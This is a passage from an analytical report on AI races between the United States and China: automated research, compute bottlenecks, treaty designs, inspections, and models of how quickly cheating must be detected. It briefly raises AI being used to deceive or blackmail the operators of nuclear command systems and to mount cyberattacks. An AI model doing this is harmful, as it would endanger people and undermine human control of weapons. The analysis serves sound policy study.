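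Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path, eight months behind the leader. When software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 3.4 times as good as the rival's. By the end of the nine accelerating doublings, it is about 90 times as good, although the rival is still only eight months behind, because the leader now progresses much more in eight months. If the rival also has fewer chips, its research will probably accelerate more slowly and the delay will grow.

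### Could a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

Twenty million automated researchers would produce many ideas, but they would need computing power to test them. If each test requires a large experiment, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies' response gives some evidence of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing better small experiments. If it is below 1, the lack of computing power for experiments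 eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers can replace computing power quite easily. But as models grow, a realistic experiment may need more computing power too, so they made a second estimate based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

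In the first case, progress accelerates if r is above 1, as before. In the second, it accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers alone could then have started an intelligence explosion.

The data can't settle which case is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate.

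If research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, a ceiling on computing power would hold back automated researchers as well as human ones. If small experiments are enough, a state could obey the ceiling and still pull away from its rival. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some methods work well only in large models, so r would probably be lower under a fixed ceiling.

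Training time could also be a constraint. The largest training runs can last three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with software doubling in quality every two weeks. Developers could keep improving an existing model through post-training, but nobody knows how much better that would make it.

There is little sign so far that automation has caused a general acceleration. IFP reports that Epoch AI's tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Fable 5.2's record in November was above the earlier trend, but one result can't show whether automated research was responsible. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

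### What would make a lead decisive?

A 90-fold lead in software quality would be decisive only if the leader could use the software to gain power over its rival before the rival caught up or responded.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would have to meet two conditions to give a decisive military advantage. It would have to produce an extremely rapid leap in military ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Before attacking, the leader would need to be confident that it could destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or stop them from reaching their targets.

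To be decisive, an economic advantage would have to be so large that the rival gave in to avoid ruin or exclusion from trade. Building such an advantage would probably take years. Even if AI made the leader's economy grow 20 percentage points a year faster than its rival's, an eight-month lead would increase the size of the leader's economy relative to the rival's by only about 13 per cent.

In cyberspace, the leader would have to break into many separate systems at about the same time. It would then have to keep them disabled until the rival surrendered, or attack physically before the rival repaired them. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours to take over one simulated company network that nobody was defending.

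### The case for a decisive edge

Some prominent people in AI expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

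The research feedback is the strongest support for their view. If research moved ten times as fast as it does now, eight months would bring almost seven years of progress at today's pace, which is longer than any lead in the table of past innovations. The advance could also come in many fields at once, so the rival might not know which weapon or method of attack to prepare for.

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no state or company can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They think a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. The leader might also find an unforeseen way round a defence. Human operators are an obvious target, because disconnecting a nuclear command system from the internet doesn't protect the officers who run it from deception or blackmail.

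### The case against

The political scientist James Fearon makes the best argument against a decisive edge, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI might become far more intelligent than people, and asks what it would still struggle to do.

A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. AI could improve the plan, but it couldn't supply the results of a realistic test. Bunn and Tsipis made a similar point about Soviet attacks on American silos, which are much easier to find than submarines.

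The defender could also respond cheaply by adding decoys, moving its forces at random or disconnecting more of its command system from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If a missile defence were perfect, a rival might instead smuggle in small nuclear bombs, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

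Nuclear weapons also reduce the value of economic strength. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which size and skill usually win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of disaster. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can bid higher.

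Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from one that has them. An AI that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own side's could greatly help conventional forces for a short time. China might use better targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon also admits to having no good answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

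These doubts have some historical support. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, a much clearer lead than any in AI today. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government did not start one, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

Even in conventional war, a better AI model may not be decisive. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that military power will also depend on drone factories, battlefield data and armed forces willing to change. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, whereas a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. Most Chinese drones are civilian products, so the comparison exaggerates the military gap, but even if the United States were several months ahead in AI models, it would still have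 to build the drone factories it lacks.

Today's best models are also less dependable than their test scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### The assumption that divides them

The two sides disagree most about whether AI will also shorten the work that comes after research. Suppose a new weapon needs a year of research and three years of building, testing and training. If AI makes only the research ten times as fast, the weapon is ready in just over three years instead of four, and a rival eight months behind has time to notice and respond. But a cyberattack might need a year of research and only two weeks of preparation. The same speedup would make it ready in less than two months, well within the eight-month lead.

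People who expect a decisive edge assume either that software will be enough or that AI will greatly speed up the physical work too. Doubters assume that factories, field tests and training will still take years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the doubters may be right, since even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments and supplies of specialised materials.

On present evidence, an eight-month lead is unlikely to give either the United States or China a decisive edge over the other, because each has nuclear weapons that the other could not reliably destroy. A decisive edge over a country without nuclear weapons is much more plausible. In a conflict between the United States and China, the danger is greatest in cyberspace, where an attack needs little physical preparation. But victims can repair much of the damage, so the attacker would have to exploit it quickly.

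Leaders may judge this differently. Huntington thought the danger of war was greatest at the start of an arms race, but that it also rose just before one side overtook the other. The side about to lose its superiority may decide to fight while it is still ahead. Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to AI. If a government believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first, even at the risk of a wider war. A race in quality is therefore safer than a race in numbers only while both sides expect another chance to catch up.

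## What could an AI agreement limit besides chips?

An agreement could restrain the quality of AI models in at least five ways. Each gives inspectors something to observe, but leaves some progress unrestricted and reveals information about the inspected state to a rival.

| Limit | What inspectors observe | What escapes | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold that falls over time | Operations used in each run | Better methods until the next cut, and longer use of finished models | Where the chips are and how heavily their owner uses them |
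| Capability tests | Results on set tasks | Secret models, and abilities the testers fail to bring out | What the model can do and where it fails |
| Restrictions on research | What researchers work on and publish | Small groups working in secret | Who the key researchers are and what they know |
| Audited training | Code, data and unfinished versions of the model | Runs at undeclared sites | Most of what it needs to copy the method |
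| Shared research | Published methods | Discoveries a laboratory keeps to itself | The methods, along with everyone else |

Capability tests are the most direct of the five, because they measure what worries the other side. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a test can reveal a violation only after the model exists. By then, its owner may have copied the weights to another site. Tests may therefore be more useful for deciding when to tighten other limits.

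### A halt to training and research

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and they want states to stop improving general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto.

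| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to improve a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Models trained with 10²² operations have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to pass that level by accident. The ceiling of 10²⁴ is slightly below what the best open models of August 2025 needed, which leaves a margin for better methods. Existing models have a lower ceiling because between 50 and 100 of them had already used more than 10²⁴ operations. Many of their developers have published the weights, so a treaty could not recall those models, but it could forbid large improvements to them.

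Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues added a ban on research because they don't expect these limits to keep working without one. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress at that rate.

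This matters for small hidden clusters. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speed the draft assumes, 100 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in less than four months.

That breach might do little harm, since the resulting model would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-V3. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train with today's methods. The hidden cluster would need 32 years to train it. But if better methods cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, after four years the same model would take about 1.2×10²⁴ operations, and the cluster could train it in less than five months.

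The research ban would cover ways to make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover training methods designed to avoid monitoring, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Work on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. For training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to submit their code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing.

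The draft therefore covers algorithmic progress directly, but much of that progress could happen below its reporting threshold. At least half of the 36 innovations in a catalogue by Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, took less than 10²² operations. To monitor work on that scale, inspectors would have to watch people instead of chips.

### Watching the researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The coalition could monitor where these people work, interview them and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

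Governments have tried before to stop knowledge of nuclear weapons from spreading. A 1946 American law made information about the weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. In the 1990s an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills.

According to the draft, a determined intelligence agency would probably notice a large secret programme. It would be less likely to detect a few researchers with ordinary computers, especially if they were pursuing an approach unlike current AI.

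Monitoring researchers also depends on people doing the research. In August 2025 the authors thought it was not obvious that existing models could help much in creating superintelligence. A year later, models were doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision. A government can't learn about a company's research by interviewing its models or offering them asylum, as it could with employees. Inspectors would have to check what trained models were being used for, which the authors consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. The approved list would not help, because it covers only methods that change a model's weights.

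Inspectors could at least check whether the ban was working by testing each new model trained under supervision with, say, 10²³ operations and comparing it with earlier ones of the same size. If the scores kept rising, developers must have found better methods or data, and the coalition could lower its thresholds. Its director could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting cut if it was benefiting from a new method.

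### Plan A: more computing, slower methods

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. States declare their computing power, auditors check the large clusters, and developers make their research public.

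Plan A lets computing power grow but holds back algorithmic progress, so most improvement comes from hardware. This makes verification easier because inspectors can count chips. If the restraints on new algorithms worked, each country could see roughly how fast the other was advancing.

One reader of the announcement objected to the idea of slowing research by publishing it. The reader argued that the Transformer spread because Google published it, and that an even more efficient method could spread the same way to anyone with modest hardware. This reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for sharing advanced work. Others replied that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

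Secrecy would create a different problem. Another reader asked what would stop Washington or Beijing from secretly using an extremely efficient method that both knew and kept from everyone else. Either government could also secretly use a published method, but publication makes it less likely that one will surprise the other with a method nobody else has. Publishing some methods doesn't prove that a laboratory has published all of them. Auditors could look for models that perform much better than the published methods and declared computing power can explain, but a state could hide such a model from them.

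Another commenter preferred to reverse Plan A's priorities by restricting computing power heavily and letting methods improve, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Which approach is better depends on where algorithmic progress comes from. If most of it helps only larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, Plan A's growing supply of chips would make existing methods more valuable, and a firm cap on computing power would restrain hardware and methods together. If it comes mainly from better training data, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, a cap would restrain methods less, and direct limits on them would matter more.

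### Is there anything like a missile test?

Soviet engineers had to flight-test a MIRV before they could rely on it, and American radars could track the tests. The closest equivalent in AI is a large training run. Some methods show their full advantage only in big models, so a developer may have to train one to find out whether an idea works.

Heavy electricity use doesn't by itself reveal a large training run, because a data centre that only answers questions also uses a lot. The site need not be very large either, since about 1,600 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a week. According to the draft, it is uncertain whether agencies could find a hidden site with 1,000. Foreign radars could follow a missile without the Soviet Union's permission, but inspectors will probably recognise a forbidden training run only if the state has already declared its chips and let them in.

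An agreement could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could require slow cables, so that a data centre could serve customers but not train a large model. This would work only until someone learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft bans research on training across scattered sites.

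A training run also gives less warning than the year or more that American analysts expected from Soviet MIRV tests, because the same run can show that a new method works and produce the finished model. Some improvements need no training run, such as better tools for agents or better ways of organising a team of them.

The supervised runs in the draft are more like a missile test range. A developer who used a secret, better method in one would reveal it, because inspectors would see code that was not on the approved list. But the developer could save the method for an undeclared site, whereas Soviet engineers could not hide a missile flight of thousands of kilometres.

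### What inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off in monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so states keep arming even though an agreement would be cheaper for everyone. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

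In AI, one danger is that inspection would show a rival what to attack. The draft requires each state to register the location, type and number of chips in every sizeable cluster and to update the list every 90 days. One stated advantage of concentrating chips is that they are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A government that feared an attack on its data centres would see the register as a list of targets.

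Inspectors could also learn how to match the rival's model. American analysts learned from telemetry how a Soviet missile performed, but not how to build one. An inspector who reads an AI developer's training code may learn how to train a similar model.

The draft has several safeguards, though none would stop an inspector from remembering a good idea. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, and the facility would log what they looked at. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automatic checks and admit fewer foreigners. A state that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, but the state under inspection would have to approve the team, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

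The halt on research would reduce the risk of theft, because code limited to methods that both sides already know should contain fewer secrets worth stealing. The training data could still be sensitive. Plan A would reduce the same risk by having developers publish their methods. The trade-off is hardest for an agreement that audits how each side trains its models but lets both keep developing secret methods.

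### Is counting AI a mistake in itself?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects all such designs. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research centre, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to apply "count-and-cap" verification to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a type of weapon. The same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design with "no inspectable change in inventory".

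According to a closing note, Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument, and the ideas came from a conversation between the model and one of the authors. The authors edited the text. The argument could still be right, but it should carry less weight as the considered judgement of two specialists.

The example of the three tasks is a strong objection to rules about how states use AI, because counting chips can't show whether a model is writing contracts or attacking a bank. It is a weaker objection to limits on training, since creating a large model takes many chips and inspectors can check for that without knowing what the model will do. But the objection becomes harder to answer as models take over research, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary work on the same machines.

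Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud services and skilled staff. But export controls also require officials to track chips, and their own paper gives examples of how poorly this works. Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

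Export controls can still work despite some of this, because they help the United States even if they only slow China down. A treaty ceiling has to account for nearly all of a rival's chips, including those it makes at home. But a treaty could give inspectors access to Chinese data centres, which export controls can't. The paper cites estimates that the West's control of key parts of the supply chain will weaken substantially within five to ten years, so export controls may not be a lasting alternative to a treaty.

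In their history of arms control, they also argue that past treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons it was trying to limit, while less scrupulous rivals kept learning. A country that obeyed an AI research ban might similarly lose the expertise to recognise what a cheater had discovered. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow some restricted research to continue under monitoring, which could preserve some of that expertise.

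### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The two governments are still far from either design. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same wording from the American side.

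The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods as well as to create the alert channel. Sharing methods could be a first step towards limiting capabilities, much as joint measurements helped settle the Soviet-American dispute over the size of nuclear tests.

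Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve major disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. The two presidents expect to meet in Miami in mid-December. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up that lead, and Plan A would have American developers publish the methods on which the lead partly depends.

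## How sure and how fast must detection be?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven. The inspectors would have visited sites where seismometer readings were ambiguous. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

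No inspection system finds everything, so every later agreement has also raised the question of how sure detection must be. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), American specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could achieve. They instead discussed how adequate verification was, and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to high.

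### "Adequate" verification

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all defined "adequate" verification in roughly the same way. It meant that American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance, early enough for the United States to respond effectively. *Verification: How Much is Enough?*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces the term to Nixon's instructions to the SALT delegation. Congress wrote it into law in 1977. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

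Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that Soviet leaders faced a "double bind". He argued that any cheating large enough to matter militarily would be detected in time, so the violations they could hide would hardly be worth the political risk.

One senator disliked the word "adequately" and suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if her husband said he was adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The White House (1979) later made a similar point about SALT II, citing the Senate intelligence committee's finding that without the treaty the Soviet Union would be free to hide more.

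In *SALT II: Verification* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University divided a weapons programme into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and argued that the United States could observe every stage except research. Even if it had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of the other four stages, a new weapon would go unnoticed through all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). This assumes that the chances are independent, which is optimistic, since a state that hides its factories well may also be good at hiding its tests. But a major weapon took at least ten years to develop and deploy, so an early discovery left plenty of time to respond.

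The long development times also explain why Brown stayed calm when the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had monitored Soviet missile tests. The New York Times reported in April 1979 that he expected to need about a year to restore the ability to verify SALT II adequately. He did not think the gap would be decisive, because the Soviet Union would need several years to complete a series of tests that might violate the treaty.

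It was harder to agree on what counted as significant. SIPRI describes a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosives. Verification would be adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. A violator could then produce 1 per cent a year undetected, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Although the violator would still have to build the weapons and find missiles or aircraft to carry them, Brown doubted that a president could defend such a standard in public.

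### "Effective" verification

The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Supporters of the change believed the old standard had failed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) argued that verification had not deterred Soviet violations and that these had often been militarily significant. It cited the SS-25 missile as one of the worst examples. Other critics thought even trivial violations mattered, because a state that tolerated them would find it harder to object to serious ones. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, wanted treaties that would also make ambiguous situations less likely.

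Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, stated the new standard clearly in a December 1987 speech. He said the purpose of verification was to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary". Nitze had warned in 1978 that Soviet missiles would soon threaten the Minuteman force, but he now had to defend the INF Treaty. His speech survives in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

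Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a missile. Inspectors could hope to rule this out only if they could go anywhere at any time, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right. But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to operate them or maintain bases for them without being noticed.

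This is Brown's double bind again. The INF Treaty had far more inspection than SALT II, but both men asked whether a violation would matter and whether there would be time to respond. SIPRI's book concludes that most of the disagreement was about whether a violation would matter. People who thought a small advantage gave its owner political leverage had to take small violations seriously, while those who thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence could ignore them because each side already had thousands of warheads.

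### When a small violation matters

Brown and Nitze could both assume that a significant violation would be large, or at least conspicuous. A hidden AI programme might be small and inconspicuous, because its developers can test a model indoors and need only enough chips to create it. The state can then load the model's weights onto chips that inspectors have already counted and approved in its declared data centres. A violation involving 1 per cent of a state's chips could therefore improve the work of the other 99 per cent, whereas a hidden missile did not improve the missiles in declared silos.

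The size of a hidden cluster still matters somewhat, but less as methods improve. An inspector who found a small one could count the chips and still not know how serious the violation was, because the owner might have better methods than the other side knew about.

Nuclear inspectors, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, have faced a similar problem. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that they originally concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, so inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies and, in many countries, can investigate suspicious sites more easily.

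Baker looked at agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system of each kind had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and successful concealment would not appear in the record. SIPRI quotes a sceptic on this problem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." That is true of every inspection system, so it can't show that verification fails, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on a clean record.

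AI inspectors would also have less time. With enough chips, a forbidden training run could finish in about a week, so monthly visits might miss it. Daley argues that if a system detects the run only after developers have trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". Daley proposes that chips report on their work during training, and that the parties agree in advance on a fast way to challenge suspicious activity and on penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach.

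### How quickly could a cheater catch up?

Gan's model of a pause in AI development gives a way to work out how fast detection must be. Two countries stop improving their models while one is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower passes it:

time to detect + time to restart < time to catch up

In the main example the leader can restart immediately, so its response window equals the follower's catch-up time.

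The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the speed of the follower's own research is constant:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

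Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research gains 3.4 points a month and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains 16.7 points a month at first, which would close the gap in six months if that rate held. But its gains slow to 10 points a month when 50 points remain, and to 3.4 at the end. It takes about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

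The full version of Gan's model lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI systems improve. In this version, diffusion initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan chose the model's settings to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project.

The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a follower that starts cheating after a year can do its own research twice as fast. It catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.74 months. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the cheating began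 a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the violation was found.

A ceiling on chips would help, because growth in computing power shortens the window. If that growth stopped when the pause began, the catch-up time in Gan's model would be somewhat longer than 12 months and would not shrink. If growth were faster, with computing power doubling every three months, cooperation would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

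### Enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

Monitoring has to make each country expect to lose more than it gains by cheating, but the burden of monitoring can't outweigh the benefits of the agreement. Gan calculates both limits from the value each country places on four outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
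| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

These values come from simple assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the future balance of power at a further 4. If both pause or both advance, they split the 4 equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

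If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it restarts and both countries race. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if its rival catches it and 3.2 if not. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32 per cent.

So the monitors don't have to be very good at finding violations. In the model they have a constant chance of finding a violation each month, and a 32 per cent chance over 12 months requires a rate of 0.032 findings a month. At that rate they would take an average of 31 months to find a violation, but they could deter one that needs only 12 months to succeed. SIPRI's book raised the same possibility in 1985, in discussing whether a test ban needed a 90 per cent chance of detection or whether 30 per cent would deter a violator. According to the book, the answer depended on how hostile the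 two sides were and on what a violator stood to gain or lose.

The upper limit depends on how much monitoring the countries will accept. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. Gan sets the burden of monitoring so that it would outweigh this gain above 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, monitoring at that limit gives a 49 per cent chance of detection in time, and the chance falls as the window shrinks.

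| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Chance of timely detection at the most both would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 27% |

Deterrence requires a 32 per cent chance of detection throughout. After 18.9 months, when the window for detection has shrunk to 6.89 months, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for no longer provides that chance. Monitors could still achieve it after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring required.

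The cost of monitoring strongly affects how long cooperation can last. If the cost halves, cooperation can last 31.8 months, and if it doubles, cooperation can't begin. A one-month delay in restarting shortens the possible cooperation from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same verified safety research, cooperation could last 25.5 months, because a safer pause would be worth more to both.

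A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes. If a government cheats anyway, because it is overconfident or values victory more, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Holding its chance of success to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take 0.25 findings a month. That is nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and four and a half times as much as either country would pay for. The price would have to fall by 78 per cent before they accepted that much monitoring.

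### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The table of outcomes also uses lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario behind the rest of the model, in which development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the game uses the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 per cent, cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

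The figure of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration and is unsuitable for planning a treaty. The relationships behind it are more useful. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and this is probably also true of a real agreement.

The model also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it, which need not be true. In one of Gan's calculations, the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months of the planned pause before restarting. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because the follower's research is much slower. The breakout matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead. That may be difficult when both countries have nuclear weapons. If so, cheating is less tempting and less monitoring would deter it.

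The prospects for an agreement are worse when the rivals are more closely matched. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than both countries would provide. If the two are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation can last 12.4 months if a decisive lead requires 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't begin if six months is enough.

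Equal ceilings on chips would therefore leave the leader less time to respond if they raised the follower's computing power relative to the leader's. They would still stop the growth that shortens the window, and they are the obvious terms for two great powers to propose.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real monitors would raise false alarms, and a government might hesitate for weeks before restarting a dangerous programme on ambiguous evidence. The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could make a country refuse monitoring even if it had ample resources for it.

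### How strict should the standard be?

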